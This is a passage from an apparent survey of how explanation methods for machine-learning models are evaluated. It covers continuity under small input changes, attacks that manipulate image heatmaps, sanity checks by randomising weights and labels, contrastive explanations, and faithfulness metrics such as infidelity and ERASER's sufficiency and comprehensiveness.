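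The gradient's jump reflects a real change in the function's behavior. At (1.00, 0.99), a small increase in a raises the output and a small increase in b has no effect. At (0.99, 1.00) the reverse is true, and the SHAP values barely reflect this switch. But SHAP better describes how b matters beyond such small changes. At (1.00, 0.99), b has no effect only for increases of up to 0.01. An increase of 0.05 in b would raise the output by 0.04, and if a were missing, b alone would still give 0.99.

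As with 2a + b, the two methods measure different things, so comparing a ratio of 100 with a ratio of 1 is not enough to choose between them. Continuity scores are more informative when the methods measure the same thing.

### Images altered to change the explanation

Ghorbani and colleagues first showed how large the problem could be in image classifiers by deliberately searching for bad cases. They looked for a change δ to an image that altered the explanation as much as possible without changing any pixel by more than a fixed amount or changing the predicted class. They tried to push the most important pixels down the ranking, move the centre of the heatmap, or concentrate importance in a chosen region.

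Researchers tested gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT by slightly altering 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. The altered photographs looked the same to a person and kept their labels, but their heatmaps could shift to irrelevant parts of the picture. A similar attack worked on influence functions, which explain an output by the training examples that affected it most. However, a classifier's confidence can fall a long way before the label changes, so part of the difference in explanations may have reflected a real change in the model's output.

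Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, removed most of this doubt. They chose a target heatmap in advance and looked for an altered image that minimised

‖e(x′) − target‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" (Dombrowski et al., 2019) shows that an image can be altered to produce a chosen heatmap while the network's output stays almost the same. The method minimises a loss with two terms. The first penalises the difference between the altered image's heatmap and the target heatmap. The second penalises any change in the class scores, and γ sets its weight. The experiments used 100 images for each of six explanation methods. An altered image of a dog could have the heatmap of a cat, and in one example the heatmap spelled out the words "this explanation was manipulated". The median change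 in the network's output was only about 0.001.

Their explanation for this is geometric. All the inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. For max(a, b) = 1, the surface is two straight edges that meet at a right angle at (1, 1). Moving around that corner, from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00), turns the gradient by 90 degrees without changing the output. A large ReLU network has many such corners, so an attacker can usually find one nearby.

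This suggested a remedy, which is to round off the corners. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced each ReLU by the smooth function

softplus(u) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βu))

when computing the explanation, and left the model itself alone. They proved that the direction of the gradient then changes by at most βC times the distance moved along the surface, where C depends on the network's weights. A smaller β therefore gives a tighter limit. Lowering β largely restored the original heatmaps of manipulated images, and so did SmoothGrad with enough noise. The smoothed methods were also considerably harder to manipulate when the attack targeted them directly. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a similar limit for SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME. The limit grows with the size of the model's gradients and shrinks as the noise increases,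 but does not depend on the number of features.

In the max(a, b) example, SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 0.1 gives about (0.53, 0.47) at the first point and (0.47, 0.53) at the second, so the ratio falls from 100 to about 5.6. But these numbers are the gradient of an averaged model, whose output at each point is the mean of max(a, b) over noisy copies of that point. They no longer show that a tiny increase in b at the first point has no effect on the original model's output.

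Smoothing can nevertheless make an explanation more faithful for larger changes to the input. Yeh and colleagues measured infidelity, the mean squared error when an explanation is used to predict how much a substantial change to the input will change the output. For gradients on handwritten digits, SmoothGrad cut the maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and the infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. They report that both measures improved for every method and data set, but their figures include exceptions, such as gradient times input on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where the sensitivity stayed at 1.15. They also proved that moderate smoothing lowers infidelity under certain conditions, so continuity and faithfulness do not always conflict.

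Deliberate attacks are a harder test than everyday noise. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, added random noise to CIFAR-10 images and found that the integrated gradients of a standard network, ResNet-18, hardly changed. This is consistent with the earlier attacks, since random noise seldom points in the direction that changes an explanation most. Someone concerned only with camera noise therefore needs a weaker guarantee than someone who expects an attacker to edit the images.

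### A jumpy method or a jumpy model

An explanation can change suddenly because the method is unreliable or because the model really behaves differently at the two inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered a photograph of a bull mastiff so slightly that the network's confidence went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the gradient heatmap looked remarkably different. The change in confidence is too small to explain the change in the heatmap. But as max(a, b) shows, a model's slope can jump while its output barely changes, and the gradient is supposed to measure the slope, so the heatmap may have been reporting a real change in the model's behaviour.

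The method is clearly at fault when the change comes from random sampling. Suppose two LIME runs on the same input typically differ by 0.1. Runs on two inputs that are 0.001 apart will then differ by at least about as much, so the ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input will be about 100 or more, even for a linear model. Moving the inputs closer together increases the ratio. It therefore makes sense to measure the variation between repeated runs on one input first, and to count only changes that clearly exceed it.

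LIME's explanations of images can also jump because it scores whole patches and keeps only some of them. A slight change in the image can move a patch's boundary or make LIME drop the patch. In tests on handwritten digits, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that small changes affected every method, but LIME most of all. Across their experiments, methods that alter the input and watch the output tended to be less stable than methods based on gradients. This is the opposite of the max(a, b) result, where SHAP was by far the steadier. Sampling may explain the difference, since the SHAP values in that example are exact rather than estimated.

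Testing an explanation method on a model whose behaviour is known helps show whether instability comes from the method or the model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied LIME and SHAP to two classifiers for the same kind of two-dimensional data. The explanations were fairly stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a neural network, which suggests that much of the variation came from the network. Their tests on tabular data are harder to interpret. These used random forests, which combine many decision trees and whose outputs change in steps, so some of the jumps in the explanations were probably correct.

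Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask whether explanations should be stable when the model is not. Suppose an image classifier relies partly on background noise, and on different noise in different images. They think someone debugging the model should see the noisy pixels. For someone who also wants to understand the pictured object, they would leave the noise out, even if this makes the explanation more stable than the model. Leaving it out seems risky, because a reader may conclude that the model doesn't use the noise.

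### Decision boundaries and constant explanations

Suppose a lender's model estimates the probability p that an applicant will repay, and the lender accepts anyone with p of at least 0.5. Two similar applicants have p = 0.499 and p = 0.501. Many programs explain whichever class the model predicts, so they would take the gradient of 1 − p for the first applicant and of p for the second. Every attribution would change sign even though p is almost the same for both applicants. Explaining p in both cases avoids this.

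Counterfactual explanations differ for a better reason, since the first applicant needs a small change to be accepted and the second needs none. Making their explanations more alike would mislead one of them. This is part of a wider conflict between continuity and recourse. The metrics of Agarwal and colleagues exclude such pairs because the predicted classes differ, but the local Lipschitz estimate and maximum sensitivity include them.

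A constant explanation gets a perfect score on all of these metrics, so Yeh and colleagues also measure infidelity. But a constant explanation can be informative. For the model 2a + b, the gradient is (2, 1) everywhere, which fully describes how the model responds to changes in its inputs. We can only distinguish this case from a useless constant by comparing the explanation with the model.

### Close in pixels, far apart in meaning

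Comparing two images pixel by pixel is a poor measure of how similar they are. A triangle rotated by a few degrees is still a triangle, even though many pixels have changed. Drawing thin glasses on a face changes the answer to "is this person wearing glasses?" while changing few pixels.

Huang, Mezzi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Veil of Similarity*, propose semantic continuity, which means that inputs with similar meanings should have similar explanations. They start with a reference image x₀ and change it gradually towards another class B. If the model is more confident of B for image x₁ than for image x₂, then the explanation of x₁ should be further from the explanation of x₀:

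P_B(x₁) > P_B(x₂) ⇒ D(e(x₁), e(x₀)) > D(e(x₂), e(x₀))

Here P_B is the model's confidence in class B and D is a distance between heatmaps. Using the model's confidence matters because a model may fail to detect the glasses, and in that case a faithful explanation should not change as if it had detected them.

In a simpler first experiment, a network classified circles and triangles with 100% accuracy. Huang and colleagues changed the shape and measured whether the heatmaps became steadily more different from the first one. They compared LIME with RISE, which hides random parts of the image, and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from gradients inside the network. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if a larger change in the image always goes with a larger change in the heatmap. The change in the heatmap is measured by the mean squared difference between heatmaps.

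| Change to the image | RISE | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a triangle by up to 30 degrees | 0.83 | No change in heatmap | 0.97 |
| Fading the shape into the background | 0.89 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Turning a circle into a triangle | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

Which method scores best depends on how the image is altered. Grad-CAM ranked first for rotation and fading but last when the circle became a triangle, partly because its first few heatmaps were empty. Scores also depend on how the distance between heatmaps is measured. For the rotated triangle, RISE's correlation falls from 0.83 to 0.38 with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much importance has to move, and how far, to turn one heatmap into the other. A tester can therefore bias a continuity test towards a preferred result by choosing the alteration and the distance. Huang and colleagues cite earlier experiments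 that led to the same conclusion.

They then used image generators to add glasses to 48 faces in 20 steps each. Grad-CAM was the most continuous method according to the correlations, but they preferred SHAP when they looked at the heatmaps. They based this ranking on a detailed analysis of four faces, so it is weak evidence about the methods in general.

The same problem arises for explanations in words. A paraphrase may share few words with the original question and still mean the same, while adding "not" reverses the meaning. To test whether a language model's stated reasons are continuous, one would have to paraphrase the question, check that the answer stays the same, and compare the two sets of reasons by meaning rather than wording. A model could still pass this test by giving the same stock reason every time.

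### A reliability score and its limits

Sengupta and colleagues combine continuity with several related demands in their Explanation Reliability Index. It rests on four axioms:

- A small change in the input should cause only a small change in the explanation.
- When two features become duplicates, merging them should not alter the explanation.
- A small update to the model should change the explanation only slightly.
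- A small shift in the data should change the average explanation only slightly.

For each kind of change, Sengupta and colleagues calculate the drift Δ, the average distance between the explanations before and after. The score is 1/(1 + Δ), so it equals 1 if the explanations stay the same and approaches 0 as the drift grows. Another score compares explanations at consecutive moments in a time series. The researchers recommend reporting the lowest score along with the mean, since an average can hide a severe failure. They also say that the axioms allow the median drift instead of the average.

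Averages suit everyday noise better than worst-case formulas, but the score can depend on units. With the Euclidean distance, if the only change is from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00), the gradient of max(a, b) scores 0.41 and SHAP scores 0.99. Expressing the output in hundredths multiplies the SHAP values by 100 and lowers their score to 0.41. A distance that ignores scale, such as the cosine distance, avoids this.

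The second axiom is also debatable. Sengupta and colleagues expect equal attributions for two perfectly redundant features. Equal attributions would be wrong for a model that uses only one of the two, as the example of height in centimetres and inches showed.

The experiments by Sengupta and colleagues call for some caution because one table reports a drift of −0.29 for SHAP, which is impossible for an average of distances, and their own method has zero drift by construction. A more useful comparison tests how well the features an explanation ranks highest predict the target. A constant explanation had a perfect score for stability over time, but its top-ranked features accounted for none of the variation in the target. Gradient times input scored only 0.21 for stability, and its top-ranked features accounted for 87%. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary but not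 sufficient for a useful explanation. The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported, but the result for gradient times input counts against the claim that it is necessary.

They also prove that continuity is sometimes impossible. Suppose that a model's output jumps at x, so that some inputs arbitrarily close to x have outputs that differ from f(x) by at least η. Suppose also that the explanation is "locally faithful", by which they mean that for some constant c > 0 and all x′ near x,

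‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ≥ c‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

Then the explanations of those nearby inputs differ from e(x) by at least cη, however close the inputs are to x, so no method that meets the condition can be continuous at x.

SHAP meets the condition whenever its baseline is fixed, because its attributions sum to the output minus the baseline output. If the output jumps by 80 points, the sum of the attributions must also jump by 80. With n features, the Euclidean change in the attributions is then at least 80/√n. For example, suppose a model's only feature is temperature, and it returns 80 at 38 degrees or more and 0 otherwise. With a baseline output of 0, SHAP gives temperature 0 points at 37.99 degrees and 80 points at 38, and both attributions are correct.

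The theorem applies only to models whose output jumps, such as decision trees, random forests and yes-or-no decisions. It doesn't cover standard ReLU networks or max(a, b), because their outputs don't jump. Its "local faithfulness" condition also excludes some perfectly accurate explanations. For example, the gradient of 2a + b stays the same when the output changes, so it fails both this condition and the semantic continuity rule. For models whose output does jump, Sengupta and colleagues suggest either smoothing the model or measuring stability only away from the jumps. In the temperature example, the second option means comparing patients on the same side of 38 degrees.

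## Contrastivity: an explanation should distinguish one outcome from another

Contrastivity means that explanations of different outcomes should differ. This rules out an explanation that never changes, which consistency and continuity both allow. Researchers also use "contrastivity" for the more demanding idea that an explanation should show why this outcome occurred rather than a particular other one. A method can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

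### Why this rather than that

The idea of a contrast comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that a why-question is incomplete until we know which alternatives the questioner has in mind. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" needs a different answer depending on whether it means why Adam rather than someone else, why the apple rather than another fruit, or why he ate it rather than leaving it alone.

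Peter Lipton argued in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. One of his examples is paresis, a late complication that few syphilis patients develop. If Jones had syphilis and Smith did not, syphilis explains why Jones rather than Smith has paresis, but not why Jones rather than another syphilis patient has it. Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) brought this work to AI researchers' attention. Nauta and colleagues quote Miller's requirement that an explanation account for an event "relative to some other event that did not occur".

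A small model shows how much the contrast can matter. It has two features, a and b, and predicts whichever of three classes has the highest score:

A = 3a + b, B = 3a, C = 0

At a = 1 and b = 1 the scores are 4, 3 and 0, so the model predicts A. The table gives the integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. SHAP gives the same numbers if both features average zero.

| Question | Quantity to explain | Attribution to a | Attribution to b |
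|---|---|---|---|
| Why does A score 4? | 3a + b | 3 | 1 |
| Why does B score 3? | 3a | 3 | 0 |
| Why A rather than B? | b | 0 | 1 |
| Why A rather than C? | 3a + b | 3 | 1 |

Feature a supplies three quarters of A's score, but it contributes nothing to A's lead over B because it adds 3 to both scores. Counterfactual explanations lead to the same conclusion, since lowering b below zero makes B win, while C can win only if a falls below −1/3 with b still at 1.

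For integrated gradients and exact SHAP values, the attribution for "A rather than B" is the attribution for A minus the attribution for B. This works only if the attributions keep their original scale, and programs often rescale each explanation before showing it. If each one is scaled to add up to 1, A gets (0.75, 0.25) and B gets (1, 0). The difference is (−0.25, 0.25), which wrongly suggests that feature a counted against A. The rescaled explanations still differ between the two classes, but they no longer show why A scored higher than B.

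A developer can also choose a contrast without noticing. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_A = e^A / (e^A + e^B + e^C), which here gives 0.72 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.01 for C. The gradient of A's score is (3, 1), but the gradient of log p_A is about (0.04, 0.28). The second gradient is the sum of A's contrasts with each rival class, weighted by the rival's probability. B is the only rival with a substantial probability, so feature b dominates. Two programs described as explaining "class A" could therefore rank the features in opposite orders because one uses the score and the other uses the probability.

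### Testing whether explanations differ

The usual test measures how much a method's explanations for two classes differ on the same input. Nauta and colleagues call this target sensitivity, and in the papers they reviewed, researchers had tested it only on heatmaps. Dembinsky and colleagues report that Pope and colleagues (2019), working on neural networks for graphs such as molecules, compared the two classes of a binary classifier. Other researchers compare the most likely class with the least likely one, or the predicted class with a random one. One common measure is the Hamming distance, which counts the features highlighted for only one of the two classes.

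Nauta and colleagues describe several variations. Wagner and colleagues wanted the explanation for a class to be empty when the input contains no evidence for that class, as with C in the example above. Some researchers alter an image slightly so that the model changes its prediction, then check that the explanation changes too. Others train a separate classifier to predict the class from the explanation alone.

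All of these tests give higher scores to explanations that differ between classes, and such explanations are easy to produce. A method that assigned a fixed random heatmap to each class would do well on most of the tests. So would one that highlighted the top left corner for cats and the top right corner for dogs, and a classifier could identify the class perfectly from its heatmaps.

Honegger (2018) proposed a related property called separability. As Nauta and colleagues summarize it, non-identical inputs from different populations must have dissimilar explanations. This seems too strong, since the gradient of 2a + b is the same for every input and is still a correct explanation.

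Explanations of two classes can also be alike because the model uses the same evidence in the same proportions for both. Suppose an image classifier scores "car" as 3a + b and "vehicle" as 6a + 2b, where a and b are input features. The attributions at (1, 1) are (3, 1) and (6, 2), which are identical after rescaling. Identical heatmaps are therefore accurate, and a method could increase its target sensitivity only by misdescribing the model.

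With two classes, the test result can depend entirely on how the program displays the explanation. Suppose a model computes s = 2a − b and predicts "yes" if s is positive and "no" otherwise. At (1, 1), the attribution for "yes rather than no" is (2, −1), and for "no rather than yes" it is (−2, 1). Both are correct answers to the contrastive question. If the program keeps the signs, the explanations are exact opposites. If it shows absolute values, as many heatmap programs do, both become (2, 1) and the test shows no difference.

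A low score therefore needs checking before it counts against a method. It counts most when the model clearly uses different evidence for the two classes, as it should for a photograph of a cat and a dog.

### Heatmaps that barely depend on the class

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a popular family of heatmap methods, to explain a network's scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on such a photograph. The two heatmaps were almost the same. With both scaled to run from 0 to 1, the sum of their absolute differences (the L1 norm) was 0.000371.

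LRP and related methods start from the score of the chosen class and pass "relevance" back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. They use their own rules instead of the gradient, and many of them pass back only positive contributions. In those methods, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. The choice of class affects only the starting vector v.

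Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, C = cγᵀ, under conditions that fully connected layers meet. Multiplying any vector v by C gives (γᵀv)c, so the pattern c is the same for every class. Only its size changes, and rescaling the heatmap removes that difference.

This can happen within a few layers. Suppose the matrix has rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and the starting relevance is (1, 0) for cat and (0, 1) for dog. After one layer, the relevance is (0.6, 0.4) for cat and (0.4, 0.6) for dog. After five layers, it is (0.50016, 0.49984) for cat and (0.49984, 0.50016) for dog.

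To see how widespread the problem was, Sixt and colleagues compared heatmaps for the correct class and a random class on 200 validation images. They measured similarity with SSIM, a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. Methods with the problem scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The methods that failed included Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop, PatternAttribution, Guided Backprop and the common settings of LRP. The reason is somewhat different for Guided Backprop, which sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass.

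DeepLIFT was the only method with modified rules that passed. Its rules let positive and negative relevance affect each other, and when the researchers removed this mixing, its heatmaps converged like those of the other methods. So DeepLIFT can separate classes even though it gives different explanations of two networks that compute the same function. Gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME avoid the problem because they either follow the gradient or use only the model's inputs and outputs.

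Other researchers had noticed the lack of class sensitivity and tried to fix it by adding a contrast between classes. Contrastive LRP subtracts the heatmap for all other classes from the heatmap for the chosen one. Sixt and colleagues found that this doesn't solve the underlying problem. If two heatmaps are nearly identical, their difference is tiny, and brightening it to make it visible doesn't add information about the later layers. Contrastive Excitation Backprop, which brings negative weights into the last layer, does increase class sensitivity, but Sixt and colleagues expect the effect to disappear in networks with more fully connected layers.

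They suggest two reasons why few people had noticed the fault. People can easily blame the network when a heatmap looks odd, and the standard image collections show one kind of object per picture, so nobody sees the cat's heatmap next to the dog's. They also concede that the fault may not matter much for some uses. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, local low-level features are enough to predict the disease, and the scans contain no conflicting evidence for another class.

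### Randomising the weights and the labels

Sixt and colleagues were following up an earlier, better-known set of tests. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had noticed that some heatmaps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a classical tool that marks sharp transitions in an image. An edge detector uses no model and no training data, so it can't explain a prediction. Its output can still look like an explanation to someone who expects to see the bird highlighted, because it traces the outlines of objects.

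"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests that compare explanations of different models rather than different classes. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down to the input. If the heatmap depends on what the network has learned, it should change. The second trains a new network on the same images with the labels shuffled. The network can memorise the shuffled labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images in the paper, but it does no better than guessing on new images. Its heatmaps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the real labels. If heatmaps for CT scans stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they could not have been showing how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

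Adebayo and colleagues ran the first check on Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and both checks on small networks that classify digits and pictures of clothing.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, becomes more disconnected |
| Guided Backprop | Stays the same | Changes somewhat but still highlights the digit |
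| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, outline of the object remains | Signs change, outline of the object remains |

Sixt and colleagues later confirmed a bug in the code behind the Guided Backprop result. The bug had kept the method's heatmaps identical even when the early layers were random. In their corrected version, the heatmaps still did not depend on the later layers, so the main finding stands.

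For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the original and the new attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random when signs were kept, but it stayed high for absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues explain this by the multiplication with the input. A black background pixel has the value 0, and 0 times any gradient is 0, so the digit's outline survives whatever the network has learned. They treat this mainly as a danger for people who judge heatmaps by eye. The zero attributions aren't errors, though, since a pixel that equals the baseline can't have contributed to the difference from the baseline.

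### What a failed check means

Later researchers questioned whether the checks measure what they seem to. The fullest criticism came from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them had helped to invent LRP, a method that does badly on the checks, but their main arguments are mathematical, so readers can verify them. The paper also summarises earlier objections. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) showed that integrated gradients pass the weight check if the test keeps the signs of the attributions. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) showed that some methods had failed because of the choice of task rather than because they ignore the weights.

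Binder and colleagues' first argument is that noise does very well. When SSIM compares two heatmaps, part of its formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the heatmaps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two heatmaps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, which brings the whole score close to zero, and the check counts a low similarity as a success. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason why the gradient did so well.

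They also argue that a faithful heatmap shouldn't change completely when the later layers are randomised. The network computes g(φ(x)), where φ is the early layers and g is the later ones. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel, whether g is trained or random, so a faithful method must give the pixel a score of about zero in both cases. In their experiment with VGG-16, the surface of a lake and a stretch of grass were irrelevant both before and after they randomised the later layers.

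Strong signals also tend to survive randomisation. Suppose two groups contain the same number of neurons, but one group's activations are at least ten times as large, and the next layer has random weights. A theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that, when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, many of its 1,000 class scores stayed close to their old values. The LRP heatmap hardly changed either, which seems right because the model had hardly changed.

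They conclude that researchers should use the check only to pass or fail methods, not to rank those that pass. In their experiments, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did badly on the weight check but beat the gradient in a test that blurs the highlighted parts of an image. These results don't answer Sixt and colleagues' criticism, because a heatmap can pick out the regions that matter to the network in general without showing why it chose "cat" over "dog".

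Researchers have since made the check more reliable. Nauta and colleagues recommend drawing the random weights several times, in case two explanations are similar by chance, and Dembinsky and colleagues report that Hedström and colleagues (2024) average the result over noisy copies of the input. The original version is still used. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both checks to networks that locate objects in images. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the cumulative weight check to a new image classifier and finds that heatmaps from before and after randomization have low similarity. The paper takes this as a sign that the model really uses the highlighted regions, but low similarity isn't enough to show that, because random noise would have produced it too.

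### Plausible or faithful

The two main surveys classify these tests differently. Nauta and colleagues put the label check under contrastivity and the weight check under correctness. Dembinsky and colleagues put both checks under fidelity and split the remaining tests into two metrics. "Input contrastivity" is the share of inputs, or pairs of inputs, that get different explanations. "Output contrastivity" is the difference between explanations of two classes for one input. Both count towards plausibility, and input contrastivity also counts partly towards fidelity.

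Different inputs can correctly receive the same explanation, as with 2a + b, where the weights are the same for every input. But when a network uses different weights to score "cat" and "dog", and a method returns the same heatmap for both, the method has left out part of what the network does. Sixt and colleagues make this point about the last layer, which is responsible for the final prediction. Their heatmaps of the cat and the dog look plausible but are not faithful to the network.

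### The contrast the user had in mind

Suppose that in the first example, class A is a lender's decision to refuse a loan, B is a loan at a high rate, and C is a loan at the normal rate. Feature a measures missed payments and b measures debt, both on scales where zero is average. The lender refuses an applicant with a = 1 and b = 1. The developer has set the program to compare each decision with the runner-up, which is B in this case, so the reason it gives the applicant is her debt.

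She had expected the normal rate. Compared with C, missed payments contribute three times as much to the refusal as debt does. If she trusts the explanation and brings her debt below average, the lender will offer her the high rate, but reducing her debt further will not by itself get her the normal one. The explanation was accurate and would have passed a target-sensitivity test, but it did not tell her why she was refused rather than offered the normal rate.

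She might also want to compare herself with another person, as in Lipton's example of Jones and Smith, and the baseline can express this contrast. Suppose the lender also refused her neighbour, who has a = 0 and b = 1, but his score for refusal was 1 and hers was 4. With him as the baseline, integrated gradients attribute the whole difference of 3 to her missed payments. If she instead compares how far refusal outscored the high-rate loan in each case, the attribution is (0, 0), because the margin is 1 for both of them.

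A program with three possible decisions can show every contrast. This is impractical for a language model, which gives a score to each of the tens of thousands of words or word fragments that could come next. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". Much of what raises the score of "are" also raises the score of "is", since both are common verbs that fit the position. Explaining the difference between the two scores removes this shared support, and if the model has learned the grammar, most of the remaining credit should go to "keys". A contrast between "are" and "were" would concern tense instead, and "keys" might get no credit. A developer explaining such a model has to ask the user which alternative they expected or guess it.

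## Faithfulness, the property the others cannot replace

An explanation can address the contrast the user had in mind and still misdescribe the model. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, describe a credit-scoring model that has learned to assign a low score to everyone from one ethnic group. If most people in the group also have low incomes, a simple imitation of the model that uses only income can match its scores closely. Anyone who trusted the imitation would conclude that the model is unbiased.

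Suppose the model gives group members 40 points and everyone else 100, and the lender accepts applicants with at least 70. In the lender's data, group members earn £20,000 and everyone else earns £50,000. An explanation method fits the rule "2 points for every £1,000 of income", which reproduces every score. The method is consistent, because it produces the same rule each time, and continuous, because the rule gives similar applicants similar attributions. It is also contrastive, because it attributes the 60-point gap between a refused applicant and an accepted one to income, and gives £35,000 as the income she would have needed. But the model does not use income, so she would still get 40 points if she earned £35,000 or £50,000.

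Tests of consistency, continuity and contrastivity mostly compare explanations with one another. Faithfulness compares an explanation with the model, so it can expose this mistake. Potyka and colleagues ask that the sign of an attribution match the direction in which the output moves when the feature increases, and that its size match the strength of the effect. The income rule meets neither requirement. They also show that such requirements can often be met only near one input. If an anomaly detector's score depends on x², increasing x lowers the score when x is negative and raises it when x is positive, so no single sign is right for every input.

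### Why looking at an explanation is not enough

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. People can judge only whether an explanation convinces them, which is plausibility. If they understood the model well enough to check the explanation, they wouldn't need it. Comparing explanations with reasons that people wrote for the correct answer has the same fault, since a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may look nothing like a good reason. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be a plausible but unfaithful explanation, such as one that persuades a judge that she knows why a model predicted that a defendant would reoffend.

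They also reject users' task performance as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's output.

One objection is that people can use explanations to predict what the model will do, as well as rate them. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls simulatability, which is how well people can make such predictions, a special case of faithfulness. On that view, a model's raw weights are perfectly faithful because a computer can reproduce every output from them, but they are useless to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list forward simulation among the existing tests of faithfulness.

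Forward simulation can be misleading, though. With two possible answers, a participant who knows the right one could work out the model's output from the punctuation trick alone. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) reports a similar warning from Hase and colleagues, that we can learn little about an explanation from a simulator's success if the explanation leaks the answer. Counterfactual simulation is less prone to this problem because punctuation highlighted in one text doesn't help anyone predict the output for an altered text.

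People sometimes know part of what a model does, but for the newsgroup classifier they learned this from a word count, not from how the explanation looked. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore seem right to exclude ratings of how good an explanation looks, but their rule is too broad if it also excludes predictions that people make from an explanation.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions, whose validity they leave open:

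- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

If the assumption about two models holds, a method that violates implementation invariance is unfaithful. If the assumption about similar inputs holds, so is a method that violates continuity. Satisfying either criterion does not show that a method is faithful, as the income rule shows. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular tasks or kinds of input, instead of collecting counterexamples.

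### Predicting changes and deleting features

The infidelity of Yeh and colleagues measures how well an attribution φ predicts what happens to the output when the input changes from x to x − I:

INFD = E_I [ (Σ Iᵢφᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

E_I is the average over random changes I, which the tester chooses, and lower infidelity is better. For 2a + b at a = 1 and b = 3, the gradient (2, 1) predicts every change exactly, so its infidelity is zero. The integrated gradients (2, 3) score badly if a tester puts them straight into the formula. Deleting b means I = (0, 3), so the predicted drop is 9 when the real one is 3. The prediction is wrong because the formula multiplies I by an effect per unit, and 3 is already b's whole contribution. Dividing each contribution by the feature's distance from the baseline gives (2, 1) again. Yeh and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare per-unit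 effects and whole contributions separately.

Which method has the lowest infidelity depends largely on the choice of the perturbation I. Yeh and colleagues proved that it is the gradient if I is a tiny change to one feature. If I deletes random sets of features with suitable weights, the scores with the lowest infidelity, each multiplied by its feature's value, are the Shapley values. The model max(a, b) at (1, 1) shows how different choices of I can favor different attributions. Deleting a or b alone leaves the output at 1, so the attribution (0, 0) predicts both results exactly. Deleting both lowers the output to 0, a drop of 1 that (1/2, 1/2) predicts exactly and (0, 0) misses.

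Other metrics test a selection of features instead of a full set of scores. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two of them for text classifiers. Let r be the selected words (the "rationale"), x∖r the text without them, and m(x) the probability the model gives to the class it originally predicted:

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

Sufficiency should be low, because the selected words alone should support the prediction. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the prediction should weaken without them.

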